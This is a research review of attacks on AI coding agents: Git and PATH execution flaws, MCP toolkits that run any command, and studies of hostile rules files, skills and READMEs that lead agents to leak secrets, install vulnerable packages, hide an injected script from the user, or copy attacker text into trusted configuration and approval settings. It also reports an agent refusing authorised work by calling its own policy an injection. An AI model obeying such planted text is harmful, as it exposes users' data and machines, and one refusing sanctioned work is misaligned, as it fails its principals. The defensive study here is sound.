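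Claude Code's history shows how easily either approach can fail. In November 2025, version 2.0.34 stopped checking Git's status before the trust prompt, but Sonar found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands at that stage, including one that read the project's history. Sonar tried Git's setting for a program that displays long output, which failed because Claude Code captured the output itself. The setting for an external comparison program also failed, because Claude Code had asked only for file names. Sonar then combined a setting that makes Git verify signatures whenever it reads the history with another that names the program to verify them with. This worked until Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.71.

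Manifold found that the original startup behaviour had returned in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026, and Anthropic patched it again within days. Manifold also found that the command for sending code to a paid cloud review, which Anthropic had added after Sonar's findings, could start a program through a different Git setting. Manifold has not named the setting. paddo infers that Claude Code removes dangerous settings separately at each place where it calls Git, so Anthropic could forget to remove one whenever it adds a feature that uses Git.

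OpenAI seems to have had a similar difficulty. It published three CVEs for Codex on the same day, each for a different Git setting: `core.fsmonitor`, the setting for where Git looks for its hooks (described in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590*), and one involving a filter that Git applies to files. Steven quotes a 2017 warning from Git's mailing list that a great many of Git's options can run commands and that anyone trying to mark the unsafe ones would probably miss some.

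Later versions of Claude Code look better protected. paddo tested 2.1.259 with a hostile `core.fsmonitor` setting, in the mode meant for unattended runs, and nothing ran. On 9 September grith examined versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found built-in overrides for `core.fsmonitor` and Git hooks, along with the 2022 protection. Neither tested the cloud review command, and overrides for known settings don't show that Anthropic has dealt with an unnamed one. Manifold's test of 1 September is therefore still the best evidence on that route.

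### After the user trusts the folder

Delaying execution until the user trusts a project protects only users who might decline. Check Point's first report to Anthropic, in July 2025, concerned a session-start hook that ran after the user had agreed. The trust prompt at the time mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected to be asked again before the hook ran. When they clicked to proceed, the calculator opened without another prompt. Anthropic responded in August 2025 by making the warning clearer.

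Anthropic has since replied to Adversa AI's *TrustFall* that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. On that view, the two tests that Datadog Security Labs published in August 2026 show the products working normally. The tests are still informative because Datadog avoided hooks, the setting that a cautious reviewer would check first and that Codex by then made users review separately.

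In Codex, Datadog Security Labs used a project's local MCP servers, which start without a separate approval. A project's Codex settings can specify the program to start, its arguments, its working directory and its environment variables. The model didn't have to call any of the server's tools, and a program used this way doesn't need to offer any.

The Claude Code test was less direct and harder to spot. During startup, Claude Code called Git without giving its full path, so the system searched for it in the folders listed in `PATH`, which a trusted project could set. Datadog put a project folder first in that list and placed a script named `git` in it, which Claude Code's automatic queries then ran. The script recorded that it had run and passed each query to the real Git, so the session continued as usual. A reviewer looking for hooks, servers or suspicious commands in the settings would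 have found only a list of folders.

Cursor had a related weakness that required no setting. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Cursor for Windows looked for Git in several places when it loaded a project, including the project folder. An attacker could put a program with the right name in that folder, and an ordinary clone would copy it along with the rest of the project. Mindgard had reported the problem in December 2025, and seven months later Cursor had issued neither a patch nor an advisory.

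### Why a list of forbidden variables stays incomplete

Stopping projects from setting `PATH` would block the attack in Datadog's second test, but other variables have similar effects. `BASH_ENV` names a file that the Bash shell runs when it starts a script. `NODE_OPTIONS` and `PYTHONPATH` can make JavaScript and Python programs load code of the attacker's choosing. These variables take effect only when a suitable program starts, which may be long after the trust prompt.

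A harness could forbid all of those as well, but any program can decide what a variable means to it. The developers of Claude Code can't list the variables that matter to a company's in-house build tool, or to a package that somebody will publish next month. Even a complete list of variables that lead to code execution would not have included the one used in CVE-2026-21852, which held only a web address.

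Some of the dangerous environment variables also have ordinary uses. A project may need to change `PATH` so that everyone runs the same version of a compiler, and the harness can't determine from the variable's name alone whether the added folder contains that compiler or an attacker's program.

### MCP toolkits that start whatever they are given

Codex started Datadog's program because many MCP servers are local programs that the agent is meant to start. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argued that this design is itself a vulnerability. It focused on the official toolkits that developers use to add MCP to their own applications in Python, TypeScript, Java and other languages.

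An application connects to a local MCP server by giving the toolkit a command and its arguments. The toolkit runs the command without first checking that it starts an MCP server, then tries to exchange messages with the program through standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. OX Security demonstrated that if the command does something else, the toolkit reports an error only after the command has run.

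Running the command is dangerous if someone other than the application's developer can supply it, and OX found many applications where outsiders could. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered users only remote MCP servers, but its backend also accepted local ones. OX altered a connection request on its way to Letta and ran a command on the company's production machines. LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach it change its MCP settings without logging in, and OX counted more than 915 copies on the public internet. LangFlow's maintainers acknowledged the report in March 2026, two months after OX first sent it.

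OX made over 30 such disclosures. Its April list showed patches for LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT but no fix for most of the other products. OX's larger figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, should be treated with more caution. Downloads measure how widely developers use the toolkits, and many of those developers will never let a stranger fill in the command.

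Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design. It told OX that the behaviour was "expected" and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the toolkit. By then MCP formally belonged to a Linux Foundation body, as Tom's Hardware notes, but the project's security policy also excludes attacks between an application and a local server it has started, since both may run with the same privileges. However, according to the security firm Cantina, the project's guidance treats setting up a local server as a risk of arbitrary code execution, which calls for the user's explicit consent and a sandbox.

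The maintainers' reply is reasonable for the toolkit. A function that starts local servers has to start programs, and it can't determine whether a command came from the user, a colleague or a stranger's project. The application is much better placed to determine this. CVE-2025-59536 was a failure in the application, because Claude Code asked for consent but then accepted the project's settings in place of the user's answer.

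OX still has a good argument that the toolkits could warn developers better. It proposed an option that developers would have to switch on before passing arbitrary commands, which would at least make the danger visible in the code. It also proposed that toolkits accept only commands from an approved list, but it bypassed a similar defense in Flowise, another tool for building agents, in one step. Flowise already allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from their arguments, but one of the permitted programs can run other commands.

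## What do agents do when the attacker writes the instructions they are meant to follow?

An attacker who writes an instruction file, a skill or a project's README needs the model to follow the instructions, unlike one who gets a program into the agent's settings. The stronger recent models usually refuse an obviously harmful instruction, such as one to reveal a private key. They are much worse at refusing when the harm depends on facts they don't have, such as who owns the server that receives a backup.

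### Why refusing is difficult

A skill, like an instruction file, is meant to contain instructions, so the model has to pick out a bad one among good ones. Good instructions can look strange too. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that skills often describe systems the model doesn't know, with their own procedures and rules.

Ordinary setup work involves most of the actions an attacker wants. Developers routinely tell agents to install packages, run scripts, read credentials and contact servers. An instruction to install packages from an unfamiliar server could be an attack, but many companies run their own package servers, and a legitimate instruction to use one could look the same.

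Models have less information for judging a skill's behavior than they had for earlier extensions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in 2024. A plugin had to list its operations in a fixed format and ran its code on the provider's servers, whereas a skill describes its work in free prose and can include scripts that run on the user's machine. The skills standard has no binding declaration of the files and servers a skill needs, so a model has nothing to check an unexpected upload against.

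### Hidden instructions in rules files

The best-known early demonstration is the Rules File Backdoor, a technique that Karliner (2025) described in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* and that his company, Pillar Security, named. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both read rules files, which contain standing guidance much as `CLAUDE.md` does. Pillar wrote a harmless-looking rules file that also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters. A model can read these characters, but neither an editor nor GitHub's pull request review page displayed them.

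Pillar then asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply to the user didn't mention the script. The hidden text had presented the script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on Copilot, but neither demonstration measured how often the attack would work.

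Cursor told Pillar in March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept that position after a second, more detailed report. GitHub initially replied that users must review Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). People who clone a project without viewing the file on the website won't see the warning, and malicious instructions in plain text don't trigger it.

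### Setup steps that leak private files

Later experiments showed that attackers don't need invisible text. Kao and colleagues collected README files from 500 public projects in five programming languages and added a visible step that would send a private file to somebody else. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had terminal and internet access. For each condition they drew 200 files at random, and repeated the draw three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine, which happened in up to 85% of runs.

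Direct commands worked best, because the agent more often skipped a step as optional when the researchers phrased it as a suggestion. The kind of action mattered more than the phrasing. An instruction to copy the file to a server from the command line succeeded in six of seven runs, but an instruction to email it to someone succeeded in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues infer that the agent had learned to treat email as risky but did not recognise the same risk in a file operation. Seven runs per condition are too few to give precise rates, but the gap is large.

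The researchers also asked 15 people at a European university to each read three of the altered READMEs and mark any sentence that needed clarifying, revising or removing. Nobody identified the planted instruction as an attack. In 40% of the 45 questionnaires, readers complained only about grammar or phrasing, and in about 7% they expressed vague unease without finding the cause. The researchers did not call this a security review because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading, so a reviewer looking for attacks might do better.

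### Harmful on its face, or harmful in context

The steps that Kao and colleagues planted all served the same theft. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) instead compared three instructions that differed in how obviously harmful they were. The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted one of these instructions in its files, and gave the agent a routine request.

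The first instruction, presented as an audit requirement, told the agent to begin every new program with code that prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. The second told it to install an old, known-vulnerable version of a common Python package before running the tests. The third told it to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The table shows how often each agent complied in ten runs.

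| Agent and model | Print the private key | Install the vulnerable package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never wrote the code that reveals the key, but nearly always installed the package. The two instructions were in different files, which complicates the comparison. But the instruction about the key was in the file that the harness loads automatically, where it should have had the most authority, so its location probably doesn't explain why it failed.

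Opus 4.7 could recognize that the package version had known vulnerabilities. It pointed them out in one of ten runs, where it refused the instruction and used a safer method. In the other nine, it treated the instruction as normal setup and didn't check. GPT-5.2's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate but left the installation to the user. In one case it copied the instruction into `AGENTS.md`, the most trusted file in the workspace.

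Schmotz and colleagues tested the role of context more directly. They planted instructions in 23 skills and paired them with realistic tasks, for a total of 202 combinations. They called 30 of the instructions obvious, because no agent should ever carry them out. One was to encrypt the user's files, send the passwords to the attacker and delete the originals. The other 41 were contextual. One, in a skill for making presentations, was to upload a copy of every edited document to a "central server", which could be theft or a company's backup procedure.

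To find out which it was, the researchers gave the agent a policy that either authorised the action or prohibited it. A model that applied the policies perfectly would carry out the action in every authorised run and in no prohibited one. The table shows the share of runs in which six of the tested models carried out the planted instruction.

| Model | Obvious | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorised | Contextual, prohibited |
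|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |

These contextual rates come from the paper's full results table. The main text gives higher rates, from 41% to 79%, for the condition without a policy and doesn't explain the difference.

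None of the 11 models in the full table came close to applying the policies perfectly. The largest gap between how often a model carried out authorised and prohibited steps was under 30 percentage points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Most models carried out a step less often when a policy prohibited it than when there was no policy, so the prohibition had some effect. But GPT-5.2 also carried out the step less often when the policy authorised it, which looks more like general caution than a correct reading of the rule.

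Opus 4.5 went furthest in this direction and almost never carried out an authorised step. In one run it called both the skill's instruction and the policy authorising that instruction a prompt injection. The policy was in the system prompt, but its all-caps heading resembled the wording attackers use to sound official. The researchers tried several other headings without reliably changing the result. An organisation using such a model would be safer from a hostile skill, but its own backup procedure might not run.

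Sonnet 4.5's 46.3% on obvious attacks is harder to excuse because no context could make such attacks acceptable, though some were obvious only to someone who opened the accompanying script. One skill included an instruction to run a file integrity check after each task, but the script for that check deleted the user's files.

### Where the harmful step is hidden

In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded more often when the harmful step was in a script than when it was in the skill's text. Contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with scripts and 53.8% with text, and obvious attacks 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases the models ran the script without reading it first.

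Kao and colleagues found that their attack worked somewhat better when the README linked to a document containing the instruction than when the README contained it directly. The attack succeeded less often once the agent had to follow more than two links.

An attacker can also put supporting text in a skill's short description, which the harness gives the model before the user makes any request. In tests of three models, this raised the average attack success rate from 46.8% to 64.5%. When a policy prohibited the action, the rate rose by almost the same amount, from 26.1% to 43.7%. The description only has to make the harmful step seem a normal part of what the skill does, and doesn't need to contain the step itself.

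The agent's own work can make a later attack more convincing. Gadgil and colleagues ran some of their tests over several sessions. In the first session, Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker's instruction in 60% of runs and added the code that prints the private key. When the user asked for another program in a later session, it added the code in every run. By then the project often contained a program with the same code, so the instruction appeared to describe an established convention.

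### What the user asks for

The user's request determines which files an agent reads and which it executes. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this by planting code in 20 real projects. If it ran, the code would send a secret to a test server. They mainly tested Codex with GPT-5.4, in 1,920 runs that varied the task, the wording of the request, the agent's skills and rules, and how the code was hidden. The agent could act without asking for approval.

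In this experiment, the attack code was in build and test files rather than instruction files. The model could trigger it without following any hostile advice, simply by carrying out the user's request without first noticing what a file would do. The experiment is still relevant to hostile instructions because "run the tests" is one of the most ordinary things an instruction file can tell an agent to do.

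| Task | Secret sent | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |

The most dangerous request was to run the tests. The agent gave even fewer warnings when fixing bugs or adding features, but it was less likely to execute the poisoned file during those tasks.

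Once the agent had read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded more often when the task was to run a project's tests (51.3% of runs) than when it was to set the project up (26.4%). These figures are from runs without added skills or rules. The agent read the file less often in test runs (72.3%) than in setup runs (86.4%), so the difference doesn't come from how often it saw the hostile code. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious command in the package settings during setup and warned the user. When asked to run the same project's tests, it treated a poisoned test file as part of the test infrastructure and kept fixing and rerunning the tests. However, the setup and test attacks used different files, so the kind of file may explain part of the gap.

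The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, incomplete requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. Zhu and colleagues suggest at one point that the agent explored the project more thoroughly when it had less to go on, but their case study supports a simpler explanation, that the agent did less work. In that case, it made 37 tool calls after the short request, compared with 52 after the full one, and happened to stop before reaching the tests that contained the attack.

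Schmotz and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference when they varied the user's task but kept the skill and the position of the planted instruction the same. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, changing the task could determine whether the agent ran the poisoned file at all.

### Insecure code and what the agent reports

An attacker can also use an instruction file to weaken the code that an agent writes. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote moderate and insistent versions of a file that discouraged defensive checks, such as checking that a program stays within the memory it is supposed to use. Without mentioning security, the file argued, as engineering guidance might, that internal code should trust the data it receives.

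The researchers gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with two Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They tested each result with an input known to crash the original flawed program. Adding a hostile file changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Of 204 pairs of results, 15 were secure only without the hostile file and 15 were secure only with it.

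This is some evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, and a change affecting fewer than six tasks would have been indistinguishable from chance. The agents did read the files, and in at least one case Claude Code said it had followed one. After producing insecure code, it wrote, "As the project's CLAUDE.md asks, I added no extra null or bounds checks". It also warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault.

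Claude Code mentioned the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages, so a careful user would often have learned of its influence. OpenCode's models often discussed the file in their reasoning but rarely mentioned it in their final messages. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message mentioned it in only four of them. Recognising the attack didn't reliably protect the code. On one task, DeepSeek called the file an adversarial instruction and decided to ignore it, but still produced insecure code.

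Even an agent that detects the attack and tells the user may leave the planted instruction in place. When Gadgil and colleagues' workspace contained an instruction to print the private key, Opus 4.7 refused in every run of the repeated test but never removed the instruction. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 mostly deleted it and wrote a rule against such requests. In the credit card test, Opus 4.7 usually asked the user whether to delete the planted rule. Asking is reasonable, since agents that rewrite their own instructions without permission create other problems, but the text remains available to the next session, which might use a weaker model.

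An agent's warning can also come too late to stop an attack. When Zhu and colleagues added protective rules to the agent's skills, it gave warnings in 14.8% of runs, up from 10.1%. Successful attacks fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but that difference was within the margin of error.

### Different measures of success

The attack success rates in these experiments aren't directly comparable, because the researchers defined success differently. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), which tested Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, used the loosest definition, counting a run as successful if the agent merely showed an intention to carry out the harmful command.

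| Test | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, main test | Private data reached an outside server |
| Kao and colleagues, simulation | The model called a function that would have leaked data |
| Schmotz and colleagues | A model acting as judge found evidence that the planted instruction had run |
| Gadgil and colleagues | The agent did what the planted instruction asked |
| Zhu and colleagues | The secret reached a test server |
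| Santos de Moura and colleagues | No single event; they compared the security of code written with and without the file |
| *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* | The agent ran the command or showed an intention to run it |

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on what the test measures. Kao and colleagues gave their attack to OpenDevin, another agent, which found the private file and issued a correct command to send it out. The command failed because OpenDevin ran in a container that blocked outgoing traffic. The attack would count as a success if the test measured what the model tried to do, and as a failure if it measured whether data escaped. Both measures are useful, since the first shows how the model handles hostile instructions and the second shows whether the whole system protects the user.

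Kao and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the simulation. Between 46% and 79% of attacks led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. The 85% in the main test is therefore not evidence that Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable than those models.

### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models seem to resist plainly malicious instructions better. In *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.5 never wrote the code that prints the private key, whereas the older GPT-5.2 did so in 30% of runs. Ordinary prompt injections also usually fail. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 attacks that people had hidden in text on GitHub, and four of five current models never carried one out. The fifth, a small, fast model, carried out about one in five. Some of the resistance was crude, since Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. These attacks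 also lacked the authority of an instruction file, so the result may not hold for instruction files.

Newer models may also be more likely to treat forceful wording as a sign of an attack, though an attacker can respond by writing more calmly. Direct commands worked best on Sonnet 3.7. By contrast, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged the insistent version of the hostile instruction file as an attack in a third of its sessions but never flagged the moderate version. Opus 4.7 cited the phrase "extremely important to follow" as one sign that the credit card rule was an injection.

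There is much less evidence of progress on instructions that are harmful only in context. GPT-5.5 installed the vulnerable package in 80% of runs. In *Skill-Inject*, when no policy was given, Gemini 3 Flash carried out contextual instructions in 67.6% of runs, compared with 37.4% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model also carried out authorised instructions more often, so it seems better at following skills, whoever wrote them. None of these results is a controlled comparison over time, and most of the models in *Skill-Inject* date from 2025.

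The harness can matter more than the model's age. In Zhu and colleagues' tests without added skills or rules, Codex leaked the secret in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 23.0% with the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 leaked it in 7.7% of runs through OpenCode. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 6.6%. But with GPT-5.4, OpenCode completed 20.6% of the users' tasks while Codex completed 36.8%, and the researchers recorded no completed tasks in Claude Code's 610 runs. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore come from agents that stopped early or from faults in the test.

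## How does untrusted text end up in trusted configuration?

Experiments with poisoned instruction files usually begin with the hostile text already in the file, but most attackers can't write to those files. They can post a comment on a bug report, publish a web page or offer a package for download. The agent gives text from these sources little authority and discards it when the session ends. In a mixed attack, the attacker gets the agent's model or harness to move the text somewhere more trusted.

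### Role and scope as two kinds of privilege

In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li and colleagues give a simple model of this movement. They call any place from which the harness takes text for the model a context source. Instruction files and skills are context sources, and so are tool results and lists of file names. Each source is a triple:

*S* = (*s*, *ρ*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the text, *ρ* is the message role in which the harness delivers it, and *σ* is its scope. Roles are ordered by authority and scopes by reach, from session (the narrowest) to project to user.

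Suppose an attacker controls source 1, and the same text or a close copy of it (written ≃) later appears in source 2. Message-role context privilege escalation, or M-CPE, has occurred if

*s*₁ ≃ *s*₂ and *ρ*₁ < *ρ*₂

In words, the attacker's text has moved to a role with more authority. Cross-scope context privilege escalation, or X-CPE, has occurred if

*s*₁ ≃ *s*₂ and *σ*₁ < *σ*₂

In words, the text now lasts longer or affects more projects than it did before.

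For example, a programmer asks Claude Code to look something up, and the agent fetches a web page. One line on the page asks AI agents to record a certain "project convention" in `CLAUDE.md`. The source is (line, tool, session), so the model should treat the line as information, and the line will be gone when the programmer closes the session. But if the model copies the line into `CLAUDE.md`, the copy is a new source, (line, user, project). The user role outranks the tool role and a project outranks a session, so both kinds of escalation have occurred. The next morning, Claude Code loads the same line as part of a user message, which gives the model good reason to follow it, even if the attacker has taken the web page down.

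The two kinds of escalation can also occur separately. When a harness puts a stranger's commit message in the system role for one session, only the role rises. When an agent copies a project's instruction into the user's own memory file, the role may stay the same while the scope widens to every project the user opens.

Neither condition specifies whether the model or the harness moves the text. A more careful model might refuse to move it, but can't prevent the harness from doing so.

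### Text that the harness promotes

A harness can raise text to a higher role just by collecting it. If the agent read the same text with an ordinary tool, the text would arrive in the tool role, which is the lowest role. The table gives examples from the harness versions that Li and colleagues tested.

| What the attacker writes | Harness | Role in which the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| File and folder names | Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cline | User |
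| Recent commit messages | Claude Code | System |
| A `GEMINI.md` deep inside the project | Gemini CLI | Normally system |
| A `CLAUDE.md` inside a downloaded package | Claude Code | User |
| The name and description of a skill inside a downloaded package | Claude Code | User |

Untrusted text can also enter through file names. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline (an open-source coding agent) give the model a list of the project's files to help it navigate the project. A file name can be a whole sentence, and an attacker can spread a longer instruction over several names, even if the files are empty.

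Commit messages are easy to miss in a review. In Li and colleagues' demonstration, GitHub's default view cut off a long commit message just before the hostile part. The pull request's code was harmless, so a maintainer could have read every line of it and found nothing wrong.

Nested instruction files and skills can arrive with material that the user never meant to treat as a project. In one demonstration, an artist asks Claude Code to build a website in the style of an existing one. The agent downloads that site's source code and cautiously unpacks it in a temporary folder. When it reads a page from the folder, the harness also loads the skills it finds there. One is described as a tool for customising the template, so the model uses it. Claude Code lets a skill include commands whose output becomes part of the skill's text, and the harness runs the attacker's command while preparing that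 text. The command uses only programs that the artist has already approved during the session, so no permission prompt appears.

The model's only decision about the skill was to use it, which was reasonable given its description. Li and colleagues point out that the skill always loads, but the model might ignore it.

An attacker can also exploit a harness's rule for choosing between files. If a folder contains both `AGENTS.md` and `AGENTS.override.md`, Codex reads only the override file. Li and colleagues set up Codex to review pull requests automatically and merge the ones it approved. They submitted a pull request with a serious vulnerability in a new package, plus an override file that excluded that package from the review. Codex found no problems and approved the change. When they submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the vulnerability. The review prompt was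 identical both times, and Codex followed its documented rules for instruction files.

### Text that the model copies

In other cases the agent itself writes the attacker's text to a trusted file. Ten of the 12 harnesses let the agent change its own configuration files when the user had switched off approval prompts. The other two, Claude Code and Aider, still prompted for approval.

An injection can change configuration even when the model recognises it and doesn't follow it. Cline looks for tool requests between special tags in the text of the model's reply. Li and colleagues imagined a maintainer who lets Cline read and edit files but not run commands. He asks it to check a bug report, warns it about prompt injection, and tells it to print any injection it finds instead of following it. The model recognised the injection and printed it, but the printed text contained Cline's tags for writing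 a file, so Cline wrote two files. One was an instruction file that exempted the attacker's pull requests from review. The other was Cline's own configuration file, which made it approve commands automatically from then on.

A sandbox may not help if the agent has a tool that works outside it. Li and colleagues ran Gemini CLI in a sandbox on a project with a hostile `GEMINI.md` hidden among what looked like build output. The file's instructions led the model to use Gemini CLI's memory tool, which could write to the user's memory file outside the sandbox. Deleting the project would not have removed the text from that file, and Gemini CLI would have loaded it in every later project.

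In another demonstration, a commit message disguised as a formatting rule led Claude Code to add a comment to a JavaScript file. Aider, a second agent, was running in the background in a mode that treats specially marked comments as user requests. It read the comment and changed Claude Code's settings so that some shell commands no longer needed approval. Claude Code's rule about its own configuration didn't prevent this, because a different program made the change.

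### How many routes are open

These demonstrations combine a few of the 16 attack vectors that Li and colleagues describe. Seven concern where a harness looks for text, two concern the tags it puts around the text, and seven concern its rules for selecting, replacing or reloading text.

The researchers built a tool called CORA to count the routes. It used Codex with GPT-5.5 to read each harness's source code and list the possible context sources. It then placed a random string in each source, started the harness, and looked for the string in the requests sent to the model. It started the harness twice in one project and once in another to test whether each source reached later sessions and other projects.

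CORA listed 463 sources and confirmed 282. The researchers call all 282 vulnerable, which is a little strong, because the check shows only that text placed in the source reaches the model in a particular role. An outsider may have no direct way to put text there. Of the 282, 183 entered the model's input in the system role, and 181 had project scope. Only 68 were instruction or memory files, so a user who carefully checks `AGENTS.md` is checking a small part of what the agent reads. The rest were 97 entries in configuration files, 79 sources from skills, MCP servers and similar add-ons, and 38 details of the environment, such as folder listings.

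CORA then paired the sources and found 1,761 paths along which text could rise in role, scope or both. It tested each path in two runs. In the first, the lower source contained an instruction to copy a harmless request into the higher one. For the second, CORA deleted the original instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. It counted the path as verified if the agent carried out the harmless request in the second run, for example by adding a certain phrase to its reply.

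With GPT-5.5, 1,034 paths (59%) passed this test, compared with 1,028 (58%) with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also tried two products with their makers' own models. In Claude Code, 40 of 51 paths passed with Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Opus 4.6. In Gemini CLI, 65 of 102 passed with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The planted request was harmless, so these figures are not attack success rates in the usual sense. A model had little reason to refuse the request, and one to steal a key would presumably succeed less often. But CORA built its instructions from a simple template, and Li and colleagues expect that a human expert could open more paths. The results still show that a harness will often carry innocent-looking text upwards, and that the larger of the two GPT models was no better at stopping it.

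Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline now have versions with mitigations. The researchers don't specify which routes those versions block. They want each vendor to publish a list of everything its harness loads, with the role and scope of each item, since most of this is undocumented.

### How often agents poison their own files

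Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, measured the same movement with harmful requests. They mainly studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and similar agents. These agents keep permanent files about their instructions, memories, user and personality, and reload them for each task.

The researchers used a language model to generate attacks, along with the files and web pages needed to stage them, and selected 330 for a benchmark. In 150 of these, the permanent files contain no hostile text at the start. The attacker's text is in an email, web page or document that the agent reads during its task, and the attack succeeds if the agent writes the text to a permanent file or installs a malicious skill. In another 150, the hostile text is already in a permanent file or skill, and the attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action during a later task. The remaining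 30 are ordinary prompt injections.

| Harness | Agent poisoned a permanent file or skill | Agent acted on a poisoned one | Ordinary tasks completed in the poisoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
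| Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The first five rows are averages over three or four models. Codex ran only with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code only with Sonnet 4.5, so their rows don't show which harness is safer. Their percentages also fit 60 cases per column better than 150, which suggests both were tested on fewer attacks.

The columns come from separate experiments, so multiplying their numbers doesn't give the success rate of a complete attack. The second experiment used text the researchers wrote themselves rather than text an agent had saved in the first.

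The benchmark also contains only attacks that worked when the researchers tried them on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before this selection, 20.1% of the attempts to poison a permanent file worked, compared with 46.1% of the attempts to exploit one. Getting text into the file is therefore considerably harder than exploiting it, although the two look about equally easy in the table.

Even so, one in five is a high rate for automatically generated attacks that cost less than ten cents per success. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark of ordinary prompt injections, no more than 1% of attacks succeeded against either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.5. Selection explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that saving a note for later looks much less alarming than sending away a password.

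The harness made a large difference even with the same model. GPT-5.4 poisoned a permanent file in 64.7% of cases in OpenClaw but only 9.3% in SeClaw, which was built with security in mind. SeClaw also completed far fewer of the user's tasks. ZeroClaw seems to offer a better compromise on average, but its poisoning rate varied by model, from below 20% with three of them to 63.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

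Agents were also more careful with some files than others. `SOUL.md`, which describes the agent's personality, was the easiest to poison, at 42.7% on average across five harnesses and three models. Li, Hu and colleagues think agents treat it as less sensitive. Skills were the hardest to poison in almost every harness, because the agent had to find, perhaps download, and install a whole package. But a poisoned `AGENTS.md` had the most influence afterwards, with agents acting on it in 50.9% of cases.

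### When the user asks for the change

An agent that suddenly edits its own settings may attract attention. It attracts much less if the user has asked it to edit them.

*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of AI code editors about letting an agent do configuration work. Most had already done so or were quite willing to: 80% for setting up a development environment from a README, 74% for creating or changing build settings, and 73% for updating the editor's settings. These figures are rough, because respondents were recruited from developer and academic forums and the paper gives their number as 124 in one place and 112 in another. They are still good evidence that some users let agents change configuration files.

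An attacker copies a genuine MCP server, changes the installation steps in its README, and promotes the copy online. When a developer asks an agent to install it, the agent adds the server to the MCP configuration, as it should, but it also follows the README and adds a command that runs the attacker's program before the real server starts. The server then works normally, so the developer has no particular reason to reopen the configuration file, and the attacker's program runs again every time the harness starts the server.

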